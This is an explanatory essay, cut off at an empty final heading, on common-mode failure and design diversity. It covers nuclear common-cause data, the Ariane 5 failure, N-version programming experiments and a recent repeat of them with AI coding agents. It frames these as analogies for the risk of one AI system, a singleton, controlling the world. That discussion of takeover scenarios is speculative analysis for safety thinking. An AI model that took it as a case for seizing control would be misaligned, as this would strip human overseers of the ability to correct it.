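# Common-mode failure and the loss of design diversity when one system controls everything

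## What does it mean for one system to control everything, and why might it fail all at once?

A common-mode failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. Engineers protect against breakdown by installing more than one of any component that must not stop, but a shared cause can disable them all. Three diesel generators give no more protection than one if the same dirty fuel stops all three. The usual remedy is design diversity, which means doing the same job with components of different designs so that they do not share every fault. Builders of nuclear plants, airliners and safety-critical software have spent decades finding out how much protection it gives.

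The problem can also arise at the scale of a civilization. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence expect a single AI system to end up in control of the world. Such a system might govern well for years with a mistake nobody had noticed, and have no second system ready to take over when the mistake began to do harm.

### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

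Whether a system counts as a singleton depends partly on what it can reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within its reach, and the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

The agency can take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. He also allowed for a singleton with no central institution. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency in his broad sense. So would a moral code whose followers favoured one another, if it had spread far enough to give everyone else a reason to join and was detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society.

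A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide its policy by vote. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security, and might increase its internal diversity if that served its goals. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one.

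Recent writing on AI mostly discusses the case where the single system is a machine. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with a future in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. The essay leans weakly against the idea that AI will improve itself explosively, which is how a singleton arises in most such scenarios, but it calls the whole subject highly speculative. The alternative to a singleton is a plural world, in which there are several powerful AI systems or states and none controls the rest.

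### Two alarm clocks

Someone with an early flight sets two alarm clocks. This is redundancy, having more than one component able to do the same job so that one can fail harmlessly. Suppose that each clock, for reasons of its own, fails on one morning in a hundred. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that knowing one clock failed tells you nothing about whether the other did. Then the probabilities multiply. Both clocks fail on one morning in 10,000, and a third clock brings the figure to one in a million. In general, if each of N components fails independently with probability p,

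P(all N fail) = p^N.

Littlewood (2002), in *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, observed that if components fail independently, very elementary mathematics shows how to build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable components. He also advised some scepticism about assuming independence. If the two alarm clocks share a mains supply, neither has a battery, and the power goes off one night in 200, both alarms will fail slightly more often than one morning in 200. That is about fifty times the rate found by multiplying their individual failure rates, and adding more clocks to the same supply would hardly reduce it.

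Engineers call such an event a common-mode or common-cause failure. Nuclear engineers usually use the second term, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) calls "common-mode" less precise because it describes the symptom, several components failing, not the cause. The commission's analysts reserve "common-cause failure" for shared causes that their model of the plant does not spell out. They write known dependences, such as a pump's need for electricity, explicitly into the model, so the power cut would count as an ordinary dependence. The wider sense, which covers any shared cause, is the useful one for thinking about civilizations.

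A power cut comes from outside the clock, but the more troublesome shared causes lie in the design. Describing them requires distinguishing a fault from a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard terms in computer engineering. A failure is an event in which the system stops delivering correct service. A fault is the underlying cause, and it can lie dormant for years until some condition activates it.

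The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bug Causes iPhone Alarm to Greet New Year With Silence* (2011) reports that Pat Kiernan, a morning anchor on the New York cable channel NY1, set two alarms on his iPhone for 1 January 2011 and neither went off. A dormant programming error in the phone's software had silenced one-time alarms set for 1 or 2 January. Alarms that repeated daily still worked, and Apple said all alarms would work normally again the following Monday. Thousands of other owners, many of whom had overslept, complained online that weekend. Kiernan made it to his broadcast because he had a third alarm, on an Android phone.

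His second iPhone alarm was redundancy without diversity. It could have helped if he had mistyped the time of the first, but it was useless against a bug common to both. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the mechanism in a way that applies to any program. The program's failure set is all the possible demands that it would handle wrongly, and a fault is a part of that set that it would handle correctly if someone corrected the mistake. Nobody knows which demand will come next, so whether the program fails next is a matter of chance. But it will fail on a given demand from the failure set every time until someone removes the fault. Two exact copies facing the same demand therefore fail together. If each has probability p of failing on the next demand, the probability that both fail is also p, whereas it would be p² if they failed independently.

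Industry uses design diversity to guard against common-mode failure. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes nuclear protection systems in which parallel channels of different designs read the plant's data separately, and any one of them can shut the reactor down.

A fault can lie in a system's specification, the statement of what the system should do, as well as in its hardware or program. Engineers judge a system's behaviour against its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues therefore define failure by what the system is for. Under this definition, a clock that meets its specification can still fail its owner, and people may recognise the specification fault only afterwards, from the damage.

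In early 2018, a very large number of European clocks ran slow at the same time because they relied on the same power grid. Many oven clocks, clock radios and heating timers keep time by counting the cycles of the mains current, which should run at 50 hertz on the continental grid. A dispute between Serbia and Kosovo left the grid short of energy, and from mid-January the average frequency fell to about 49.996 hertz, enough to lose about seven seconds a day. ENTSO-E, which represents the grid operators, reported in *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018) that by 6 March the clocks were close to six minutes slow across an area of 25 countries. Clocks with a quartz crystal were unaffected. The slow clocks had no broken parts or bugs. They counted cycles correctly, but their designers had assumed that the grid would hold its frequency.

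### One decision-maker, one design, one set of assumptions

"One system controls everything" can mean several things, which carry different risks and need not occur together.

One system controlling everything can mean that there is one decision-maker, which is all Bostrom's definition requires. Kiernan was the only decision-maker in his hotel room, but he used alarms of two designs, and the difference between them saved him. A singleton could also run its power stations, courts and laboratories on many different kinds of machinery. But a single decision-maker adds a shared cause of failure, because every part follows the same orders. If Kiernan had mistaken the hour of his broadcast, he would have set all three alarms wrong, and the differences between the phones would not have helped.

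Control by one system can also mean one design copied many times. This is called a monoculture, in which a whole population uses the same design, crop variety or model. A monoculture needs no central authority. The iPhone owners who overslept had each decided when to get up, but they had all bought the same product.

One system controlling everything can also mean that different designs rest on the same assumptions. An oven clock and a heating timer may have different makers, circuits and displays, and an inspector comparing the two would call them diverse. But if both keep time by assuming that the grid's frequency is accurate, both run slow when it drops. This is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the designs differ in every other way and nobody thought to question the assumption they share.

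A world run by many copies of one AI, all trained in the same way towards the same specification, would have a single decision-maker, a shared design and shared assumptions. A singleton that worked to maintain its internal diversity might have only the single decision-maker. A plural world has no single decision-maker by definition, but its rival systems could still share a design or a set of assumptions.

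### The argument in five steps

Bostrom stated the central worry about a singleton: states can go bad too, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does. "All the eggs are in one basket," he wrote. He had bad government in mind as much as bad engineering. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists single points of failure among the dangers of a centralized world, because concentrating technological capability in one place makes catastrophic accidents more likely and attracts attack and extortion. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that if only one AI is in control, alignment (giving an AI the goals that people want it to have) has to succeed on the first attempt.

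Spelled out in full, the argument makes five claims, and a reasonable person could doubt any of them.

1. The controller has a hidden flaw. The flaw may lie in the machinery or in the specification, where it would pass every test that compares behaviour with the specification. One ground for doubt is that software does not wear out and can in principle be perfect. Littlewood thought a claim of perfection believable for a program that was utterly simple, with formally specified requirements and a formal verification. The controller of a world would hardly be simple, but it might be far better than any human engineer at searching itself for mistakes.

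2. Its parts share the flaw. If only some parts had it, the others could outvote them or take over their work. Copies of one program meet this condition automatically. A controller with the internal variety that Bostrom describes might not, and then much depends on whether parts of different design really fail on different occasions.

3. The flaw takes effect faster than anyone corrects it. The European clocks drifted by seconds a day, which left weeks in which to act. The iPhone bug did its damage at the moment the alarm should have rung, before most owners had heard of it. A flaw in a world controller could resemble either. Slowness helps only if someone notices, and Avižienis and colleagues have a separate category, the unsignaled failure, for incorrect service that sets off no warning.

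4. Nothing outside the controller can repair the damage. Maintenance, as Avižienis and colleagues use the word, requires an external agent such as a repairman, and a system that nobody can practically reach for repair, like the hardware of a deep space probe, is a closed system. The slow clocks had outside help. Grid operators ran the network at an average of 50.01 hertz during March, as ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations Continental European TSOs have restored the situation to normal* (2018) records, and so gave the clocks back their lost minutes. A singleton has no neighbour to do the same for it, and its power to suppress threats to its supremacy could extend to people who wanted to change it. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be stable for ever. But standing outside the controller is different from standing outside its domain, and the citizens of a democratic singleton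 might be able to vote for a repair.

5. A plural world would have contained the failure. Containment means keeping a failure within one part of a system, so that the rest survives and can repair the damage. Bostrom believed that separate states provide some of this, through rivalry, intervention and emigration among other things, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* adds that where there are many AIs, people can learn from a faulty first one and do better with the second and third. Against this stands the possibility that the rival systems share the flaw, or that they do one another harm of a kind that a single controller would have prevented. No single authority ran the grid of those 25 countries, and the clocks went slow in all of them.

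Each claim about the controller depends on the earlier ones, so the probability that they all hold is found by multiplying the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives each of the first four even odds on that basis gets a one in sixteen chance that a flaw brings the civilization down beyond repair. The claim about a plural world compares having one system with having many. Without it, the other claims are a warning about powerful machines but not an objection to having only one, because if a world of many systems would have failed just as badly, the danger is real but gives no reason to prefer many systems.

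## Why do backups of the same design fail together?

Multiplying the separate failure rates of pumps in a nuclear plant, or of alarm clocks on one mains supply, greatly underestimates the chance that they will all fail together. Nuclear engineers have had a simple correction for this since 1974, the beta-factor model. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat counted 20 versions of it, including the original. The model has spread well beyond nuclear power, largely because it appears in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems in every industry.

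### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose each copy of a component fails with probability Q when needed. The model attributes a fraction β (beta) of those failures to causes that affect every copy at once, and the rest to causes that affect one copy alone. Each copy therefore has a probability of (1 − β)Q of failing independently, and the whole group has a probability of βQ of failing together.

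The plant loses all n copies if the shared cause strikes, or if every copy happens to fail separately on the same occasion. Adding the two probabilities, and ignoring the minute chance that both happen, gives

P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)^n + βQ.

Extra copies shrink the first term very fast. They do nothing to the second term, which does not contain n.

Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 demands (Q = 0.001) and one in twenty of those failures has a shared cause (β = 0.05).

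| Copies | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 5.09 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 5.00 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 5.00 in 100,000 |

With three pumps, separate failures coincide less than once in a billion demands, but a shared cause still stops all three about 5 times in 100,000, some 50,000 times the rate expected if all failures were independent. The second pump cuts the failure rate almost twentyfold. The third cuts it by less than 2 percent, and adding more can't bring it below βQ, the rate of shared-cause failures. A designer who halves β and installs two pumps gets a lower failure rate (about 2.6 in 100,000) than one who leaves β alone and installs a hundred.

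The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy, but some shared causes stop two pumps and leave the third running. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the model's predictions are about right for pairs but underestimate how reliable larger groups are in practice.

The alpha-factor model allows for shared failures that stop only some of the copies. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines each α_k as the share of failure events in which exactly k of the m copies fail, so α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m), where n_k is the number of such events on record. If, out of 1,000 failure events in groups of three pumps, 980 stopped one pump, 15 stopped two and 5 stopped all three, the alphas would be 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The third pump kept running in 15 of the 20 shared events,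 which a single β cannot represent. Analysts can also estimate separate alphas for each type of cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the current American estimate of α_2 is 0.0107, or about one failure event in 93. For events with an environmental cause, such as heat, vibration or debris, it is 0.0347, more than three times as high.

### Sharing a cause without sharing a broken part

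Neither model explains what makes a cause shared. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has repeatedly had to argue this point with the companies that run reactors. When a component fails because of a lapse by the company, NRC analysts estimate how likely its backups were to fail from the same lapse. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* recounts that companies have spent considerable resources trying to show that the backups were never in danger. They often test the backups successfully after the event, or point to differences between the small parts inside them.

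The commission generally accepts neither argument. A common-cause failure requires a cause to which the components are susceptible and a coupling factor, which lets that cause affect several of them. The coupling factor can be a shared design or manufacturer, but also a shared maintenance schedule, crew or room. In one of the NRC's examples, a motor-operated valve fails because someone set its limit switch wrongly. If the underlying cause was poor control of the plant's written procedures, it could also make a second valve fail in a different way, through badly installed packing or the wrong torque. An inspector who checked only the second valve's limit switch might find it correctly set and mistakenly conclude that the first failure was a one-off.

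Even if the second valve passes a test, analysts still consider that it could have failed, because they are assessing what the lapse could have done. A backup that worked this time might not have worked on another occasion. Analysts also need this rule because, if they gave full credit for everything that happened to work, they would assign a risk of zero to every incident that stopped short of damaging the reactor core.

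Two components can differ in every part and still depend on the competence of the same organisation, so a strict test of their independence has to cover more than their blueprints.

### The operating record

Complete failures are too rare for most countries to learn much from their own records, so several countries began pooling theirs in 1994. The nine current members run 202 reactors, about 48 percent of the world's total. The latest totals are 2,197 events over 209,430 group-years (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*). A group is a set of similar components doing the same job in the same system of one plant, and a group-year is one year of observing one group.

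That is about one event per group per century. Many were mild, because the database includes events in which a shared cause only degraded two or more components. But in 173 events every redundant component in the group failed, which is about one complete failure per 1,200 group-years. The rate was much higher than average for emergency diesel generators, which had 36 complete failures in 7,259 group-years, or about one per 200. Centrifugal pumps had about one per 840.

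In another 267 events, at least two components failed completely but at least one did not. These partial failures outnumber the complete ones by three to two, which is good evidence against the beta-factor model's assumption that a shared cause disables every copy. It is also evidence that a third or fourth copy of a pump or valve can be worth having. The table above understates the benefit of these extra copies, although the 173 complete failures show that its second term is real.

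Chatri and colleagues report that the main causes of complete failures are human actions in designing or operating the components, not manufacturing defects. They also describe a closer study of 142 events that showed signs of a poor safety culture. Mistakes by plant staff and inadequate procedures accounted for about 77 percent of these, but this figure cannot be applied to the whole database because the analysts had picked the events for signs of such problems. Staff maintain every component in a group by the same written procedure, and often the same people do all the work, so one misunderstanding can disable the whole group. The project's analysts therefore suggest extending design diversity to maintenance by having different people test and maintain different copies.

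The database row that seems most relevant to AI covers digital instrumentation and control. Of its 10 events, 5 were complete failures, compared with 8 percent for the database as a whole. A high proportion is what one would expect if identical programs fail identically. The 5 complete failures occurred over 59 group-years of observation, a rate about a hundred times the average for all components.

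That rate deserves very little weight. With so few events, chance could produce a count of five from a true average anywhere from about two to twelve. A more serious problem is that the 59 group-years may be too low. Digital equipment is a recent addition to the project, and the members may have entered known failures before they had counted all the equipment that was working normally. Something similar has evidently happened with another new category, failures that cross between different types of component, which has nine events and no group-years. The members plan to study the digital events for qualitative lessons.

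### Why American plants report fewer shared failures

The record of American reactors is more encouraging. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001, or 32.8 a year. The annual figure fell in every later period they list, to 21.2, 15.6, 8.8 and then 3.3 in 2017–2020. Complete failures fell just as steeply, from 5.0 a year to 0.5. The United States had about a hundred working reactors at the start and more than ninety at the end, so the size of the industry does not explain the decline.

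Ma and colleagues discuss the decline as a problem for statisticians, who will soon have too few failures to estimate the alphas. They offer no explanation for the decline, but several are plausible.

One explanation is that operators learned from each failure. An investigation will usually find and correct a wrong setting or misleading instruction that has disabled two valves, and other plants with the same valves can then correct it before it does any harm. Better defences could also have helped. Some versions of the beta-factor model estimate β from a checklist of defences, which is a fair guide to what engineers believe works: physical separation of the copies, differences between them, simplicity, careful analysis of the design, good procedures and trained staff. The list that Govardhan Rao and colleagues attribute to the partial beta factor method has 19 entries.

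The decline may simply reflect more reliable components. In the beta-factor model, the rate of shared failures is βQ, so it falls when components fail less often (a lower Q), even if β is unchanged and backups are no more independent than before. Changes in reporting could also account for some of the decline. The international project also received fewer event reports after 2000, but neither set of figures distinguishes safer plants from less complete reporting.

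Complete failures made up 15 percent of the American events in both the first period (25 of 164) and the last (2 of 13). Two events are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but there is no sign here that shared causes have become less likely to disable every copy when they occur. If the decline is real, the defences seem to have worked mainly by preventing shared causes.

The decline is therefore decent evidence that people can find and remove shared faults in a design they already use widely. This was easier because failures at the roughly one hundred reactors happened separately. When one plant lost its backup pumps, engineers there and everywhere else could still investigate.

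### Ariane 5 flight 501

The nuclear record is mostly about hardware, but a rocket accident shows much more clearly what happens when the copies are programs. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, from Kourou in French Guiana, within 40 seconds of main engine ignition. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the chain of events from radio data, the program's code and the memory of two units that searchers recovered near the launch pad.

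The two units were inertial reference systems, which measure how a rocket moves and which way it points. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a "hot" standby. If the active unit failed, the rocket's main computer was to switch to the standby at once. The units had identical hardware and software, almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

Part of that software served only to align the unit before lift-off, and its results meant nothing once the rocket was moving. On Ariane 4, the engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it to avoid changing software that worked.

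The alignment program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number never came near that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

At 36.7 seconds after the start of ignition, the number in the backup unit grew too large to convert. The program had no protection against this, so the unit's processor shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, describes the failures as simultaneous, and for practical purposes they were. The backup had already shut down when the main computer needed it.

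The rocket was destroyed about two seconds later. The active unit had put diagnostic data on the line that normally carried flight data, and the main computer processed it as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles of the boosters and then the main engine hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

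The programmers had found seven variables that might cause an error if their values grew too large, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent of its capacity, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for horizontal velocity. Checking it against the new rocket's flight path might have revealed the mistake, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier's tests did not include it. The engineers who simulated whole flights had planned to connect the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins. After the accident, investigators ran the actual software with the actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight.

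The error need not have destroyed the rocket. It was fatal because the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception, meaning any error that the program detected while running. This makes sense for random hardware faults, since the other unit can take over and the chance that the same part breaks in both at the same moment is negligible. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the requirement to a habit throughout the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. In effect, the designers had assumed that the units would fail independently, so that their failure probabilities could be multiplied. For a mistake in the shared program, β was 1, so the rule shut down both units even though their hardware was working.

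Additional identical units would have failed too, no matter how many there were. The software had a good record on Ariane 4, but every one of those flights had kept the number within the range the program could handle.

The board recommended presuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct, and rejected the opposite view. It told the project to switch off the alignment program at lift-off, to have sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, and to test the complete system with realistic flight data. None of its fourteen recommendations explicitly called for a backup with separately written software. Such a backup might have saved the flight, but its programmers would presumably have worked from the same specification, which left out the trajectory.

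## Do separately written programs fail independently?

The two guidance units on Ariane 5 ran the same software, so the same error made both the main unit and its backup fail. An obvious remedy is to have several teams write the program separately from one specification, run all the versions at once and choose the output by vote. L. Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed this method, called N-version programming, in 1978.

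A majority vote among three programs goes wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input, and there are three ways to pick the two. If each program fails with a small probability p, and the failures are independent, then

P(the vote fails) ≈ 3p².

If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, a majority vote among them would be wrong about three times in a million. Because of this, some advocates argued that the individual programs need not be very good, and one proposal was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

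By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs helped control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two programs disagreed, the A310's system disconnected itself and the crew used other procedures, while Gothenburg's signals turned red. Neither precaution would work if both programs made the same mistake at the same time.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile decision

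John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine suspected that people working alone on a hard problem tend to go wrong in the same places. They tested this statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to students in senior and graduate computer science classes and collected nine programs from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

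Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. One condition, for example, was whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. The specification had proved ambiguous in an earlier experiment on the same problem, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before they started.

The students worked in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with one another. They emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone got the answer. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. A finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a single set would have filtered out mistakes that many programs shared.

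Between May and September 1984 they ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, using fifteen computers. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per input. It counted as a failure if any of these differed from the output of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

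Whether they failed independently is a separate matter, and the individual failure rates are enough to predict how often independent programs would coincide. If program i fails with probability p_i, the chance that two or more fail on a given input is one minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one does:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i ∏_{j≠i}(1 − p_j).

Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 coincident failures, according to the recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. The standard deviation expected from chance is about 11 (the square root of 127), so the excess is about a hundred standard deviations. On some inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

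In one of the shared faults, some of the students left out the separate treatment needed for three points on a straight line. Several conditions concern three points, which usually form a triangle, and a programmer who pictures a triangle can write formulas that work for nearly every input. Students could therefore make the same omission without copying from each other.

The programs could also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different logical errors, sometimes in different parts of the solution, that produced correlated failures. They attributed this to certain special inputs that are difficult for several parts of a program at once. An engineer who compared such a pair of programs line by line would have found no common fault, and might have concluded that they could safely back each other up.

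### The quarrel with UCLA

The paper annoyed the advocates of N-version programming. Nearly all the published criticism came from Avižienis, who was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. After almost five years of it, Knight and Leveson answered their critics point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in a tone that suggests irritation.

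The critics mainly objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They described proper N-version programming as a rigorous process with rules for isolating the teams and documenting their work. Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for software on which lives depend.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Kelly's programs had failed on 27 percent of inputs, although his inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which only determined whether a program was admitted to the experiment. The programmers followed the same isolation rules as UCLA's, and some were 3,000 miles apart. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities.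 A program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience failed on some of the same inputs as one by a Virginia student who had none.

Avižienis and Lyu also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson's specification was six pages long, whereas the one for a later UCLA experiment, with six programs in six languages, was 64 pages. But both problems were tiny by industrial standards, and much of the UCLA specification consisted of instructions about algorithms, variables and data structures. Programmers who must all follow the same algorithm have less room to differ, and Knight and Leveson had deliberately left such instructions out of their specification.

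The six-language experiment was the critics' best evidence that a stricter process gave a different result. Its teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Later testing uncovered five more, again with one identical pair. These counts don't show whether the programs failed independently, because different faults can make programs fail on the same inputs, which is what matters for a vote. Knight and Leveson found no sign in the published papers that anyone at UCLA had tested the failures for independence.

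Joseph's better point was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as lost whenever most of the programs failed, even if they gave different wrong answers and the voter could have noticed the disagreement. They replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. That is true of a rocket in flight, but much less true of a railway signal, which can turn red when the programs disagree. The same three programs may therefore give good protection in a railway signal and poor protection in a rocket.

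The reply does not resolve some limits of the experiment. The experimenters had acknowledged from the start that they studied only one problem and that their programmers were students. They claimed only that these programs did not fail independently, and that nobody should assume independence for a critical system without further evidence.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and majority-voting groups of three failed on about 40. Voting therefore removed about 94 percent of the failures, and Knight and Leveson had never said it was useless. If the programs had been equally reliable and had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about 1.5 inputs in a million, according to the formula 3p², where p is the failure probability of one program. A designer who relied on that formula would have expected a system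 more than twenty times safer than the real one.

### What later experiments found

NASA paid for a larger experiment in 1985, in which 20 two-person teams from four universities wrote software for an aircraft navigation instrument. The program had to estimate the aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, even when some had broken. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues reported the results of more than 900,000 test inputs. They too rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. As many as eight programs failed on the same input. Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author, so it is hard to attribute the result to Knight's methods.

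*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, a reanalysis of the 20 programs, found that errors could cause coincident failures whether or not they were conceptually related. This agrees with what Brilliant and colleagues had seen in the missile programs.

The most favourable result for N-version programming comes from Hong Kong. Lyu, another of the critics, had moved there, and in 2002 he had 34 teams of undergraduates write software for the same navigation instrument, this time in C and from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), ran the finished programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty of the programs never failed. Fifty-seven inputs made two programs fail together, and no input made more than two fail.

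Those 57 coincidences are close to the 63 expected if the programs failed independently. Only three programs failed more than twice, on 618, 2,760 and 1,351 inputs. The expected total comes from multiplying the failure rates for each pair and adding the results. One pair failed together three times as often as expected (25 times against 8), but another pair never did, although 17 joint failures were expected. Three programs are too few to support a general conclusion, and one was so badly made that its programmers had typed in an intermediate result to suit a particular test.

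The Hong Kong teams had also made many mistakes in common before their programs reached this stage. Thirteen of the 34 mishandled the display mode, in what was probably the easiest part of the job. Four forgot to keep only the lowest 12 bits of each sensor reading. Eleven of NASA's 20 teams had made the same mistake 17 years earlier, on another continent and in another programming language. All the Hong Kong programs then had to pass the same 1,200 or so acceptance tests, which exposed these faults. Knight and Leveson had avoided a common test set because it would hide the effect they wanted to measure. But a thorough common test is a good idea when the goal is a reliable system, at least for catching mistakes that the testers think to look for.

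A direct count from Cai and colleagues' data gives a large reduction in failures, by a factor of about 450, from voting among three programs. Their own estimate of 900 to 20,000 is too high because part of their calculation counts each joint failure in just one group of three, although any two programs belong to 32 such groups.

Experiments with a few dozen programs can't show how the benefit of diversity varies from one task to another. For *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), Van der Meulen used programs from a website where anyone could submit solutions to programming problems, which had collected over 2.5 million of them. He analysed more than sixty problems, some with thousands of programs each. He looked at pairs in which one correct program is enough to keep the system safe, as in a reactor protection system where either channel can trigger a shutdown.

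When the programs were poor, they failed almost independently. As the worst were removed and average reliability improved, the remaining programs' failures became more correlated. For reliable programs, pairing reduced the chance of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs, independent failures would give a factor of 10,000. It seems that easy mistakes vary widely, and that the mistakes programmers fail to correct in their own work are more often ones other programmers also miss. Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) added only a little protection.

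The missing factor matters most where the requirements are strictest. To satisfy American regulators, engineers work to a limit of one failure of a critical airliner system in a billion flight hours, or more than 100,000 years of continuous operation. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such levels. A million inputs can be enough to show that programs fail together too often, but are far too few to show that they almost never do.

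### The same specification, forty years later

When people wrote the programs, the main obstacle to N-version programming was expense, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little help, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used these agents to repeat the missile experiment with the exact original specification.

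One experiment paired each of 23 AI models, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with one of five coding tools. Each pair was asked to write a program in Pascal, in Python and in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, 12 delivered no usable program, five crashed at once and four gave wrong answers.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. One very bad program raised the expected number, so although this ratio of 3.7 is smaller than the tenfold excess reported in 1986, it does not show that the AI programs were more independent. Within each language, programs failed together on 419 inputs, when the expected numbers were about 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

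The number 419 recurs because a single mistake accounts for nearly all the coincidences. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle is above 90 degrees, but the circumcircle can be far larger if one angle is obtuse.

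A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. In 87 pairs of programs produced by different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The 11 programs built with OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests had no failures. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle question seems hard rather than ambiguous, because it is clear enough but the tempting formula is wrong. The researchers also found an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. Two methods that are equivalent in exact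 arithmetic gave different answers under the specification's rounding rule.

### What voting removed and what it left

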